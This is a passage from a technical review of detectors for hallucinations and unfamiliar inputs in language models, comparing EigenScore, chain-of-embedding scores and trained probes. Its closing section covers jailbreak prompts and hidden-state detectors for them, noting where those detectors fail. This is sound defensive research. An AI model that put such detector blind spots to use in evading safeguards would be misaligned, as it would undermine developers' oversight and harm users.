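| 0.5 | 1.501 and 0.501 | 0.14 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.001 and 1.001 | 0.00 |

Comparing hidden states should help when two answers use different words for the same thing. The fairest test of this is a comparison with the average word overlap between the same ten answers, which uses only the output. Chen and colleagues report these AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with correct answers as the good ones:

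| Question set | Perplexity | Word overlap | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

On CoQA and SQuAD, more than half of EigenScore's lead over perplexity came from generating several answers, which can also be compared by word overlap. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, using hidden states made no difference.

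EigenScore misses any falsehood that the model repeats every time. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by cutting off unusually large and small activations while the model generates its answers. On CoQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804.

These figures also depend on how researchers decide which answers are correct. One common method, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of its six words matches. The ROUGE-L score is 0.29, below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so the answer counts as wrong.

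*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) graded the same answers with ROUGE and with another language model. On three question sets, EigenScore's average AUROC for a Llama model was 0.763 with ROUGE and 0.686 with the language model. Perplexity's rose from 0.715 to 0.725, making it higher than EigenScore's. For a Mistral model, both AUROCs fell, EigenScore's from 0.817 to 0.656 and perplexity's from 0.737 to 0.570.

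Later results show no clear winner either. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports EigenScore and perplexity results for two models on eight question sets. EigenScore was ahead in nine of the 16 comparisons and perplexity in seven, never by more than 0.08. EigenScore requires several answers to each question, and these results show little benefit from the extra computation.

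### The path of a single answer

Chain-of-embedding needs only one answer and no reference texts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. This gives a sequence of vectors from h₀, the input to the first layer, to h_L, the output of the last one. Let M(a, b) be the distance between two vectors and A(a, b) the angle between them. The simpler of their two scores, CoE-R, is:

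CoE-R = (1/L) × sum over layers l from 0 to L − 1 of [M(h_l, h_(l+1)) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(h_l, h_(l+1)) / A(h₀, h_L)]

The score rises when the path is long compared with the direct distance between its ends, and falls when the vectors turn back and forth. Suppose a network has two layers and two features, and every path starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 1). The direct distance is 1.41 and the angle between the two ends is 90°.

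| Middle point | Total distance | Total turning | CoE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), on the direct route | 1.41 | 90° | 0 |
| (3, 3), a long detour | 7.21 | 90° | 2.05 |
| (−1, 1), past the end and back | 3.24 | 180° | 0.14 |

The other score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with M as its length and A as its direction, and measures the length of the average arrow:

CoE-C = (1/L) × √((sum of M cos A)² + (sum of M sin A)²)

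This makes it less sensitive to a single extreme step.

Whereas MACS compares the path with a typical one, both of these scores rely on a general pattern that Wang and colleagues observed in one model, Qwen2-7B, where correct answers had longer paths with less turning. They compare this pattern with slow, deliberate human thinking, but the formulas don't depend on the analogy, and there is little reason to expect the pattern in every network.

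They tested the scores on seven open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Task | Perplexity | EigenScore | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Both versions did better than perplexity on average, but not always. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones, while CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.77. Someone without labelled answers could not have known which version to trust. Other scores involve a similar but less obvious choice. *D-Score* (2026), which uses the spread of hidden activations, reports results at the best layer for each model, which can only be found with labelled answers.

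*Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two signals to a path score that is almost the same as CoE-R. The first is the probability of the answer's tokens. The second compares the effects of attention across layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The signal measures whether the change that attention makes in one layer points in the same direction as the effect of attention on the feed-forward output up to four layers later.

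Averaged over five models and six question sets, the AUROC was 0.66 for the path alone, 0.66 for the attention signal alone and 0.60 for the token probabilities alone. All three together reached 0.72, compared with 0.69 without the token probabilities, so the hidden states and the output each contributed information that the other lacked.

Miao and colleagues call *Circe* training-free, but they chose the weights for each type of task using a fifth of the questions, with their correct answers. Of the two hidden-state signals, attention received 7% of the weight for reasoning tasks and 96% for knowledge tasks. The study is also not an independent check on EigenScore, because its EigenScore figures are identical to those of Wang and colleagues for the three models the two studies have in common.

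### Comparisons with trained probes

*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared training-free scores with probes trained on the hidden states of right and wrong answers. Its six tasks included school mathematics, theorem questions and questions about social situations. The table gives the average AUROC over the six tasks. MSP here is computed from token probabilities, and the probe is a logistic regression.

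| Model | MSP | Chain-of-embedding | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The probe beat chain-of-embedding in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and task. Chain-of-embedding beat MSP in only 14, a much less convincing lead over output scores than Wang and colleagues found. Some of the results are unreliable because the tests seem to have been small. For Qwen3 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, every AUROC in the table is a multiple of 0.02, as would happen if there were only 50 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one.

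Hidden states contain information about correctness that these training-free formulas miss, but a probe's advantage depends on having labelled answers from the right task. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. They scored each probe by how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least trusted ones are removed. A score of 0 is no better than removing answers at random, and 1 is as good as always removing the worst answer first.

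The table shows the results for short answers to questions. The probe is a small neural network that uses hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over the answer.

| Data used to train the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Other datasets, from the same task and another | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
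| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on Llama and 0.64 on Gemma. It beat this probe everywhere except on Llama with training data from the same dataset. The probe's score dropped less across datasets when a language model graded the answers. With that grading, the Llama probe scored 0.68 when trained on the same dataset and 0.45 when trained on one dataset from a different task.

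For long answers, such as summaries, neither approach was much use on new data. The Llama probe scored 0.32 on its own dataset and at most 0.12 on others, while the probability of the answer scored −0.01.

Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained on each dataset separately could still distinguish good answers from bad ones. The hidden states still contained the information, but the way they encoded it had changed. Balachandran found a similar gap between available and usable information for unfamiliar inputs.

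A probe can also learn to recognize the type of task instead of hallucination. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined RAGTruth, a collection of answers that are supposed to follow from supplied documents or data. With LLaMA-2 7B, about 86% of the texts written from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the summaries and answers to questions. A rule that used only the task type, flagging every text written from structured data, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP, then a leading detector based on model internals.

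Their own logistic regression probe scored 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD, which is close to guessing. The other trained detectors they transferred to SQuAD also scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall.

Training-free scores cannot pick up such shortcuts from labels, which may make them steadier across datasets. In *HalluSAE* (2026), a trained probe beat EigenScore on two of three measures on the kind of data used to train the probe, but EigenScore was ahead on two of the three on TriviaQA, which was new to the probe. Output scores are also steady for this reason. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found that a method based on output confidence generalised better to new domains than a hidden-state probe, although hidden states can carry much more information. The proposed explanation is that using a single confidence value makes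 the detector less prone to errors caused by unfamiliar features.

### Hostile prompts

The closest counterpart to an adversarial image is a jailbreak, a prompt intended to make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, whereas changes to an image's pixels are kept small. The output may also be accurate even though the model should have refused, in which case a correctness score gives no basis for flagging it.

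One approach is to record the hidden states of ordinary prompts and flag any prompt whose hidden states lie far from them. *TrajGuard* (2026) used the Mahalanobis distance to compare ordinary prompts with openly malicious ones and several kinds of jailbreak in four open models. It presents the distributions of these distances as qualitative evidence that the distance is a useful signal. It does not report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which an operator would need because most prompts are harmless.

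*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a guardrail model, a separate model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. These two labels restore the fixed list of classes that the ordinary Mahalanobis detector requires. The detector flags prompts that are far from both classes. Such a prompt could be a new kind of attack or a harmless question on a new topic, and the distance alone does not distinguish between them.

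Adding examples of attacks lets the detector look for differences in a particular direction. *SALLIE* (2026) includes a baseline that separately averages the hidden states of known attacks and ordinary prompts at each layer, then scores a new prompt by which average its hidden states are closer to. Because this method depends on examples of attacks, it may have the same trouble with unfamiliar attacks that trained detectors have with unfamiliar images.

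None of these experiments tests one score on wrong answers, unfamiliar inputs and hostile prompts together, as Capelli and colleagues did for images with MACS. Judging by their formulas, the existing scores would probably struggle on such a test. The relative distance was nearly unrelated to the quality of in-domain summaries. EigenScore measures only whether the answers agree, so it would rate a model as reliable if it complied with a hostile prompt in the same way ten times.
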